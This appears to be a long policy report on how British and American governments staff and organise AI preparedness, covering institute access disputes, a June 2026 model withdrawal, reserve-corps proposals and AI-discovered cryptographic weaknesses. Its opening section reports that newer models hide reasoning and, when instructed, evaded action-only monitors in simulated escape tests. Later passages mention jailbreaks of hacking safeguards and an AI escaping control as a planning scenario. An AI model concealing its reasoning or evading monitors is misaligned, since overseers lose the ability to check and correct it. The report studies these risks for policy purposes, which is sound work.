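On 2 December 2026, the AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that let people oversee frontier models were weakening. This finding affects all of the institute's other work.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Developers often have a second AI system read this reasoning and a record of the model's actions, and step in if something looks wrong. The institute found that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down. They are also better at controlling what the text reveals when asked to. When testers told them to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

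The institute had predicted some of this in May in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on interviews with 25 experts. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties are weakening faster than they had anticipated. The models evaded monitors because testers had told them to try, so the finding shows that models can hide things when instructed to, but does not establish that they routinely do.

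The finding matters for hiring. If written reasoning becomes a poor guide, the institute will need more researchers who can study a model's internal workings, who are among the scarcest people in the field. The institute says no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning. It will also need investigators who can reconstruct what an agent did from incomplete records. Intelligence officers and fraud investigators have long experience with subjects who conceal things, though mostly human ones. The institute already seems to be moving this way, as its October vacancies included technical roles in "Next-generation Agentic Controls and Forensics".

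Access also matters more, because companies often hide a model's full reasoning from ordinary users, and outsiders cannot repeat much of this research unless a company shares that reasoning with them.

### Access that depends on goodwill

The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, which has caused problems since its first year. In 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although companies had agreed at Bletchley to allow this. The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused (Rowe 2024, in *MPs on AI*).

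The American government caused the most serious interruption. In late September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official aim was to make sure that US systems were secure before partners saw the models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*). It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

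The White House dropped the request after 17 days (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). A month later the institute was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, so the damage seems to have been short-lived. But Britain had done nothing wrong and had no means of appeal.

When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get legal powers, Feryal Clark, then a DSIT minister, answered that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, in an exchange reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*. Baroness Lloyd gave the House of Lords much the same answer in October, also on Parallel Parliament. This is a reasonable way to regulate a hospital's diagnostic software, but it does not help much with a model that can break into company networks, because the danger begins when the model becomes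 available, before any sector starts using it.

The second reply is that cooperation works. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called Britain's early access "really, really unique" and said only the United States had anything similar. IT Pro (2026) reported that he would consider a law requiring testing if circumstances changed.

A law barring companies from selling a model in Britain until the institute had tested it would help less than its supporters suggest. A company could release the model later in Britain than elsewhere, and no British law could override an instruction from the US government. The law would be most useful against a company that objected only because testing was inconvenient, which was the complaint in 2024.

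Relying on companies' goodwill for access also gives the institute a reason to avoid criticising them. There is little public evidence on whether this affects its findings. The Zero Energy report was alarming, but it supported the "Critical" cyber rating that OpenAI had already given the model, so it does not show whether the institute would contradict a company. The financial ties are growing too. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026).

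Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute rely less on early access, support British companies that check AI systems, and build on Inspect, its free testing software, which other national institutes and independent evaluators already use. This would keep the institute useful if access stopped again. However, the work would be quite different from what its staff joined to do, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves warn against overstretching the staff.

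### From safety to security

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the secretary of state, told the chair of the Commons committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The department also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

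The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, objected to the partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that came with the change. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the group saw a turn towards military and security uses of frontier AI and warned that weaknesses in these systems could themselves threaten national security.

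Critics were right that the government had narrowed the institute's remit, and people harmed by a biased algorithm have to seek help elsewhere. The rest of its work changed less than the new name implied. The institute still studies whether models behave as intended and whether they manipulate people, and its December warning about oversight concerns safety in the old sense. For AI preparedness, closer ties with the security agencies have had clear benefits, since the NCSC helped design the hardest cyber test and helped with repairs after the August accident. Those ties may also make the institute more secretive, which outsiders would find hard to detect.

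### Do the results change decisions?

The institute's influence on companies is the easiest to document. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite DSIT's annual report for the claim that testing before release had found dozens of vulnerabilities, which companies have an interest in fixing.

Its influence in government is harder to establish, although its people are certainly close to decision-makers, apparently more so than those of the earlier reform units were. In 2025 Leung became the prime minister's AI adviser, reporting directly to him, while remaining at the institute (*Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025)). In September 2026 she also became security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In late November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the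 prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day.

Government funding has gone to the same subjects. The plan of 24 October gave £415 million to four security programmes, including £70 million for a national centre on software vulnerabilities. This is consistent with the institute's findings, but ministers had also read about AI accidents over the summer and would have heard similar advice from the NCSC. No public document links a particular decision to a particular test.

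GPT-6.2 Astra illustrates the difficulty. The institute tested the model from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released it within days, with its safeguards on. The institute published its results on 1 December, and they helped the NCSC warn organisations about what was coming. It is unknown whether the results affected the release. The institute could have asked for a delay but had no power to require one.

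## American efforts to bring AI expertise into government

Britain put much of its technical expertise on frontier AI into one institute. The United States set up a similar body in 2023, but has since renamed it twice, changed its leaders repeatedly and given it about an eighth as much money. The government has also started a much larger programme to recruit software engineers, but most of them seem to be working on things other than AI preparedness.

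### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He focused it more on national security and foreign AI, according to IFP, a Washington think tank that has studied its budget. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses the president's preferred term for AI.

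According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's job is to lead unclassified evaluations of whether AI systems could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological or chemical weapons. It also looks for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI, and compares American and foreign systems.

The centre is also the industry's main point of contact in government, and it represents American interests against foreign rules that the US government considers burdensome. These duties give it reasons to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it tests. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) put the spread and adoption of AI first among the centre's five focus areas. None of the five mentioned accidents or models that escape control, although the centre has since issued guidance on responding to incidents during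 training and testing.

The centre gets much of its domain expertise from other agencies. A taskforce on AI and national security connects it with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 people from more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. That month the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in classified settings before release (Nextgov/FCW, *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, 2026). The centre's arrangement with other agencies resembles the British one, in which AI researchers run the tests and security agencies help them choose what to look for.

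The main difference is money. All but the last of the American figures below come from IFP. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports the last, an estimate by Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who sponsors a bill to give the centre a basis in law.

| Budget | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| Congress's funding for fiscal 2026 | $10 million |
| The same, with part of a loan from another federal fund | About $15 million |
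| IFP's estimate for a minimal version of the centre | $26 million |
| The administration's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for doing everything the administration has asked of it | $84 million |
| Obernolte's estimate of what it needs | Close to $100 million |

IFP assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people and leave nothing for computing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Obernolte in January 2026 that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported.

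Even $84 million may be too little. IFP expects that tests can run for many years without major changes, and it budgets computing at only about 8% of staff and overhead costs. If models beat new tests as quickly as they beat Britain's hardest cyber range, the centre will have to keep most of its test builders permanently and pay more for longer runs.

### Four leaders in two years

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left soon after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and later joined Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, but gave the job to Chris Fall while Burns was still in the process of joining (The Daily Signal, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned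 in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has since been the centre's acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026).

Choosing a science administrator over an AI researcher was not obviously a mistake, since the British institute's directors did not come from AI companies either. But some of its senior researchers did. The American centre has had no permanent director since July and, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, has lost other staff.

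Officials in the White House have meanwhile taken more control. In October The Information reported that three senior officials from the centre would move there and report to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the arrangement was informal. Critics fear that political staff will alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

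Outsiders have little means of checking. Sen. Budd's office (2026) published a letter on 26 June asking Kratsios and Cairncross about reports that the centre had to stop publishing its test results. NIST's news page still includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, and draft guidance, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. The Associated Press therefore went too far when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The missing results seem to be those for American models, which a government preparing for AI harm would most need to explain to the public.

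### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with safeguards against use in hacking. On 12 June Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national, in any country, use Fable 5 or its sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone that evening. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

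Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that an urgent report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, set off a scramble in the White House. Anthropic said the government believed somebody had found a jailbreak for the safeguard meant to stop Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities. Lutnick gave a broader reason in his letter. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models.

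It is unclear who assessed that risk. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the AI centre's job, according to S&P Global (2026). Nobody has published the centre's assessment. Reuters quoted a person close to Anthropic who said that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If both accounts are right, the government reversed its approval within three days.

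There could be a good reason for that, since a jailbreak may come to light only after testing ends. But the British institute has found a way past the protections of every system it has tested, so nobody should have been surprised that a jailbreak existed. The harder question was how much this one mattered. Anthropic said the jailbreak exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. Some may have been customers who wanted the model back, but they also knew what hackers could already do without it.

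The officials known to have managed the crisis had other backgrounds. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Lutnick and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, played leading roles, and both came from finance. Technical teams from the Commerce Department led the talks with Anthropic, and Cairncross joined some of the talks. The government did use technical experts, but the public record mostly shows them working on how to end the ban Lutnick had already imposed.

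The procedure also left out people with relevant expertise. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications, and their staff know a good deal about foreign militaries and weapons. Kessler said the kind of letter Lutnick sent did not need their formal approval. Export control specialists told Reuters that the rules do not cover software that people use remotely, which is how customers use most AI models. People who run online services could also have predicted that a ban on foreign nationals would become a ban on everybody. Lutnick may have accepted that outcome, but no public evidence shows that he considered it.

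One argument for the order is that the government acted within days, and a serious threat might not have left more time. Lifting the controls after 18 days doesn't prove that they were unnecessary, because Anthropic and the government spent much of that time discussing how to fix the problem. Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, praised Anthropic's cooperation but doubted that the government could compel the next company to cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread.

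The June episode closely resembled one of three scenarios in a 2024 paper on emergency preparedness by Akash Wasil and colleagues. In that scenario, users get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons, whereas the June case involved hacking. The other two scenarios were an AI system that escapes control and a foreign theft of a model's weights. Wasil and colleagues wanted officials to plan responses to such cases in advance. In June the government had a legal power it had never used and apparently no agreed plan for using it.

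The president's executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary testing before release, did little to fix this. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, pointed out that the order does not explain how the agencies responsible for testing will find staff. The center added that the order seems to rely on the Treasury for leadership, though the department has far more expertise in bank security than in AI.

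### Tech Force

The government caused part of the shortage itself. The Biden administration had recruited AI specialists across the government after an executive order in October 2023, so many of them were probably still on probation, and therefore easiest to dismiss, when the mass dismissals of early 2025 began. The closure of 18F and staff losses at the Digital Service made the shortage worse. The Brennan Center says cuts also eliminated decades of cybersecurity expertise. The Trump administration's later recruitment therefore partly replaces people it had let go.

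The main replacement is the US Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched in December 2025 to bring technologists, mostly early in their careers, into agencies for two years. OPM takes and reviews applications centrally, then offers candidates to agencies. The first cohort was supposed to have 1,000 people. In May 2026 OPM had hired about 200, and only 10 had started work. About 60 were at work by June, and "just about 500" by 17 November, according to Scott Kupor, OPM's director, in FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

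Kupor said the programme was "going really well", and an OPM spokesperson said it would reach its goal. Half the target after almost a year is still a large intake compared with the US Digital Service, which had about 100 staff more than a year after it opened. But the delays came from the ordinary federal hiring process, which the programme was meant to bypass. The Energy Department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, said that onboarding recruits took a long time even after OPM had found them. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security approvals for cloud services, wrote on LinkedIn that the preference for military veterans had made hiring difficult. GSA put him on temporary leave over the post.

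The Pentagon started its own branch of Tech Force, War Force, at the end of June (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). It also offers two-year terms. The announcement promised young recruits access to "policymaking and national-scale impact" (Tucker, 2026, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*). There is also a NASA Force, and Kupor plans similar schemes for other departments.

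In September President Trump suggested an "AI Force" comparable to the Space Force (Graham (2026), in *Trump floats creating an ‘AI Force’*). On 4 October he instead announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). This is the coordinating group under Jay Clayton, not a new military service. Its first task is to carry out a voluntary agreement with six AI developers, and Clayton may let the companies set up their own safety and security standards body, as reported by Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. That would leave much of the expert work with the industry.

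### Adoption or preparedness

Nearly everything the administration has published about these engineers concerns using AI and improving government software. The Pentagon presents War Force as part of a strategy to automate and improve government technology (Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers*). This work is worthwhile, partly because the June controls would have been less disruptive for any agency with a second system ready, and engineers who know an agency's software could build one. Some recruits may also work on security, which helps against any attacker.

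Helping agencies adopt AI is a different job from judging a frontier model or planning for an emergency. A recruit who builds a tool to summarise Defense Department contracts learns little about whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen. Adoption can also make preparedness harder, since services that depend on a model fail when the model does. The AI centre, which does the work closest to preparedness, has money for a few dozen people, while Tech Force has already placed about 500.

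It is also unclear who works with the recruits. The plan was to put them under managers from private companies rather than career officials. If the engineer and the manager are both new to government, they could repeat the problem with the Veterans Affairs script, where nobody writing the instructions knew what a hospital needed. The Medicaid team, by contrast, worked with state caseworkers from the first day. Tech Force would fit that model if agencies assigned each recruit to an experienced official. Some may already do this, but OPM has released little about recruits' daily work.

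### Why outsiders cannot come quickly

Permanent staff will never cover every emergency. LawAI argues that the government could not afford to keep hundreds of AI specialists at competitive salaries, and that the most current knowledge is in companies, universities and nonprofits. Mahmood makes the same point about federal pay, which tops out at around $250,000, a fraction of what the industry offers even an average AI specialist.

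LawAI examined the ways an agency could bring in outsiders and found three that were promising.

| Route | Main advantage | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment | The government can share the cost with the person's employer | Excludes companies that operate for profit, including AI developers |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Can bring in people from private companies | They may not do work that regular staff already do |
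| Schedule A appointment, outside the usual hiring competition | Few limits on the kind of work | No cost-sharing, so the person may take a large pay cut |

Even these faster routes routinely take three to six months. If the Commerce Department had started hiring an expert on the day of the June order, that person would have arrived between September and December, long after the controls had ended.

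Security clearances can take longer. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and access to the most sensitive intelligence can take six months to more than a year. Many clearances are open only to citizens, which rules out a large share of the AI experts working in the United States. Britain's institute has looser nationality rules for its technical jobs. American rules on past drug use put off other experts, particularly in Silicon Valley.

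Conflict-of-interest rules are the third obstacle. Many AI researchers own shares or stock options in their employer, and officials may not work on matters that affect their own investments. Selling these holdings for a few weeks of service is unattractive, and some restrictions continue after the person leaves government. LawAI acknowledges that the rules prevent people from profiting from public office.

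Hiring managers at agencies often cannot tell a strong AI specialist from a weak one, and several agencies could compete for the same few people without knowing it. An employer may also refuse to lend staff when its own model has gone wrong, because it will need those experts itself.

The engineers who repaired HealthCare.gov started within days, partly because a contractor could pay them by the hour and almost nothing about the site was secret. An AI emergency might involve classified intelligence or a company's most valuable trade secrets, so the government might need to vet engineers before they start. DOGE's access to the Treasury's payment systems shows the danger of skipping that vetting.

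### A reserve corps

LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps, a group of experts whom the government would vet and clear before any crisis. Reservists would keep their ordinary jobs, serve for short periods, and receive pay and job protection similar to military reservists'. The White House, the Energy Department, Homeland Security or NIST could run it. LawAI thinks this is the only one of its six proposals that might come close to solving the problem by itself.

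The corps would also train together regularly, which may be its most valuable feature because it would give AI specialists and experts in other fields time to learn each other's technical language. The training would be much less useful if only AI specialists attended. A reservist should meet a power grid's engineers before examining the grid's AI monitor.

Some of the other proposals could start sooner. Agencies could list the AI experts they already employ, along with their clearances. They could add clauses to existing contracts that let them call on a research organisation immediately, and pay some experts a retainer to be available. LawAI also wants agencies to accept one another's clearances, use more interim ones and consider only recent drug use when vetting people.

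Wasil and colleagues addressed the same problem but concentrated on how the government would detect a threat and respond to it. The two approaches depend on each other. Reservists who arrived during the June episode would still have needed someone to tell them which question to answer, and a written plan would have been of little use if nobody in government could assess the jailbreak.

The main objection to a reserve corps is that its most useful members would come from the companies under examination. In June, the people who knew Fable 5 best worked for Anthropic, and many of the other qualified people worked for its competitors. An Anthropic employee might have played down the jailbreak, a competitor's employee might have exaggerated it, and either could have learned secrets valuable to their employer. Even honest members would face suspicion, and a company that disliked the result could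 easily use that to attack it.

Moves from government to AI companies also cause distrust. Fortune suggested that Anthropic's hiring of Kelly and other former Biden officials may have worsened its relations with the Trump administration. Reservists would be special government employees, as Elon Musk was at DOGE.

LawAI wants safeguards against undue influence if Congress opens cost-shared assignments to AI companies. Early vetting would let officials decide in advance which reservists must stay away from which company's models. The government could also limit reservists to testing and advice, leave the decision to a permanent official, and record every file the reservists open. University and nonprofit researchers would have fewer conflicts, but many have not seen the companies' newest systems. In June, these safeguards would have helped little unless the permanent official understood the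 advice.

### What Congress might require

Obernolte's bill would give the centre a basis in statute, which Mahmood also says it lacks. The US Digital Service lacked one too, which made it easy to repurpose. A statute would make it harder for one secretary to redirect the staff and easier for Congress to set aside money for their pay, though it would not hire anyone by itself.

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three broader proposals, according to the newsletter Transformer: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, which would require far more people who can evaluate models than the centre has now.

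The SAFE AI Act would place the heaviest demands on its staff, because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would need to understand the companies' research and be independent enough to report what the companies would rather keep quiet. Recruiting them from the same companies would be the quickest way to get that skill, but would put their independence in doubt. Most of the draft's measures would start after 18 months. LawAI estimates that each appointment takes three to six months, or up to a year or more if it requires the highest clearances, so the new regulator would have to begin hiring almost as soon as the bill passed.

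## The cryptography findings of late 2026

After the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the next surprise from frontier AI came in cryptography, where governments had spent years preparing for a different threat. Standards writers, intelligence agencies, academic cryptographers and the AI companies that had made the discoveries did most of the public work. No technologist-led unit took charge this time.

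### What cryptography protects

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep information secret and to prove who sent it. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) gives everyday examples such as bank logins, private calls and Wi-Fi networks. Engineers also rely on cryptography to keep hackers out of cars and power grids.

Two computers that have never been in contact have usually used RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography to agree on a secret key. Software companies also use these two families of algorithm to sign updates, so that a phone can check that an update is genuine. Each family relies on a mathematical problem that nobody is known to be able to solve in a useful amount of time. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but cryptographers trust them because many people have tried for decades to solve them and failed.

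A large enough quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could solve them. The danger begins earlier, because a spy agency can record encrypted messages now and read them once it has such a machine. NIST therefore ran an open competition for replacements and published the first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. The new algorithms run on ordinary computers but rely on different mathematics. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are grids of points in a very large number of dimensions.

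### Two separate findings

AI had already produced a smaller warning in July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers had used a model to find better attacks on HAWK, a candidate for a future signature standard, and on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

The findings of late 2026 came in two sets, and many people confused them.

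| | Lattice results | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What they concern | The mathematics behind two post-quantum standards | Some algorithms now in use |
| When the public heard | 30 November | 2 December from US agencies, 5 December from the companies |
| What is public | The results themselves | Neither the algorithms nor the methods |
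| Who assessed them | A panel of cryptographers, in public | US and British agencies, in private |
| Official view | NIST is still confident in its standards | No immediate threat, but organisations should switch faster |

### The published lattice results

Anthropic sent its lattice results to several cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication. They responded as the newly formed, 21-member Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

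The CIRG panel published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as the results. Anthropic had found a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems. Against the standards as people use them, the attack would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. It matters because it shows that making the systems larger in a certain way would add less security than cryptographers had believed. The panel expected somebody to improve the attack soon, and said it was not yet known whether improvements would reduce the computation needed for a practical break.

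CIRG advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, since a much smaller quantum computer would break the old algorithms. But it also recommended choosing the highest security level each application could support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and building systems that let engineers replace a scheme quickly. It urged NIST to standardise more designs, even if they are less efficient.

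On 2 December, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that Britain's NCSC had also told organisations to keep to their existing timetables. The next day, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. Anthropic was a little more cautious, saying the work had lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice that both standards use.

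### The weaknesses nobody has described

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) revealed the second set of findings in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*. They wrote that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that they did not see "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told the operators of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their switch to post-quantum algorithms. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call that day.

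The agencies' encryption warning came two days after Anthropic published research on a related subject, and it named no companies or algorithms. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) could not tell whether the warning referred to that research. Experts who spoke to Geller (2026) for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to switch quickly.

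The NCSC cleared up part of the confusion on 3 December, when its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice work (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to use it. Two days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had each found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the mathematics, so they have always existed and no software patch can remove them. The companies added that the post-quantum standards do not have these flaws.

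### Telling the government first

Both companies reported their findings to the US government before telling the public, and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

Security researchers usually report a flaw to the people who can fix it before making it public, but a widely used algorithm has no single owner who can fix it. The government was a reasonable substitute because it could warn every sector at once and its agencies could check the mathematics. Publishing the method would have helped attackers long before most organisations could replace the algorithm.

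The choice of agency is more awkward, because the NSA both protects American systems and breaks other people's codes, so it has a use for this kind of discovery. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the government's process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws already favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He also writes that, as he understands it, the cryptographers who know the details are sworn to secrecy and would lose access to further information if they spoke. NIST is responsible for the civilian standards, yet the most useful technical information has come from the NSA, which much of the field distrusts.

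Telling one government first also leaves every other country dependent on it for the news. The NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred questions about who had made it to the NSA. People in countries without such a partnership presumably use many of the same algorithms, but they had to wait for a press release.

### Who could judge what

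Only cryptographers could establish whether a result was correct and whether it mattered. After the July findings, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that some claims are easy to check. If an attack runs in a few hours, its discoverers can share the code for anyone to run. A modest speed-up of an impractical attack is much harder to check. A computer can verify every step of a proof, but someone, often an expert, still has to check that the theorem means what people think it means.

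Judging a finding's importance takes the same knowledge. A headline about AI attacking the standards meant to replace today's encryption would alarm most ministers, and might well alarm an AI researcher who knew only that the proof was correct. The panel could explain that the attack needed far too much computation to be practical. Its members used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate the computation required, which sped up their work, but they still decided what to calculate.

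AI researchers had to answer questions about the models rather than the mathematics. Anthropic reported finding no better non-quantum attack on any mainstream lattice system. That is reassuring only if the model made a serious attempt, and a cryptographer cannot tell this from the result alone. CIRG therefore asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break and how much effort they had spent on each. Another question is when other developers' models will be able to find the same weaknesses. Two companies reached their findings separately, which suggests that a third could too. As with the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, the time and cost of a successful run matter almost as much as the success.

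AI researchers are also responsible for stopping customers from doing the same thing. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models. Cryptographers and AI researchers are unlikely to know whether a foreign government already has the discovery, which is a question for intelligence analysts.

Engineers have by far the largest job, because they must find and replace the old algorithms. Some of this work is almost invisible to users. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get the improvement without doing anything. In *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (2026), Jacob Hoffman-Andrews and Erica Portnoy of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, advised ordinary users to keep their software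 up to date.

Old and specialised equipment is harder to upgrade. The NSA warned that organisations that buy systems without the new protections may later have to replace the hardware. It told operators to find and remove several methods not approved for government use, and suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap where an upgrade is not yet possible. Soghoian fears that the change will be like the effort to fix the year 2000 computer bug, but rushed, without the years of planning and testing, and that important systems will fail during it. Cryptographers can specify the new algorithm, but they need the staff who run the machines in a hospital or railway to tell them which ones will stop working when somebody installs it.

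### What was ready beforehand

Much of the response consisted of urging people to speed up work they had already agreed to do. The table draws on Matishak and Martin for the US order, Martin for Britain, the companies' joint statement, and Otto (2026), *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, for the January deadline.

| Who must switch | Deadline | Effect of the findings |
|---|---|---|
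| US national security systems | 1 January 2027, for new purchases | The NSA urged operators to speed up |
| The most important US federal systems | 2030 for agreeing keys, 2031 for signatures | NIST urged faster progress |
| Remaining US federal systems | 2035 | NIST urged faster progress |
| Highest-priority British systems | End of 2030 | None, but Whitehouse stressed that it was not optional |
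| Anthropic and OpenAI's own systems | First half of 2027 | Brought forward from several years later |

President Trump had set the federal dates by executive order in June. Without the standards behind those dates, the NSA would have faced a much worse choice in December, between keeping quiet and warning people about a danger without offering a remedy. Such a warning would mainly have told attackers where to look. NIST's competition took about eight years, and no surge hiring scheme could have repeated it in the weeks after the companies reported their findings, however many cryptographers it brought in.

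The people were also ready. CIRG was new, but Anthropic evidently knew whom to approach, and the panel agreed on a detailed public assessment within two weeks. Strangers would have found that very difficult, and the panel's speed probably owes a lot to the years cryptographers have spent proposing candidate standards and attacking one another's. The NSA and NCSC already had a secure way to share secrets. Eight companies, several of them fierce competitors, could endorse the same advice on the day it appeared because they had been moving towards the same standards.

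The strongest lesson of the episode so far for AI preparedness is that agreed standards and networks of specialists take years to build, so a government can use them in a crisis only if they already exist. In most other AI emergencies, no tested replacement would be ready.

Governments were also lucky that the replacements, which they had commissioned because of quantum computers, did not share the weaknesses that AI found. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green had said in July that AI could hardly have become good at breaking cryptography at a better time, because the world was already changing its algorithms. The exception, he said, would be if AI undermined all the hard problems at once.

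Nobody can rule that out, and the lattice results are a reason to take it seriously. The NSA's call surprised the security expert Bruce Schneier, who pointed out in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that the new algorithms are all relatively young. People have had less time to attack them than RSA. Combining old and new schemes, as CIRG suggests, protects against an unexpected weakness in either one. Being able to change algorithms easily also protects against this. The NCSC calls this "cryptographic agility" and recommended it in a blog post of that name on 3 December 2026. An organisation that spends the next few years building one new algorithm permanently into its equipment could face the same problem again.

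### What is still unknown

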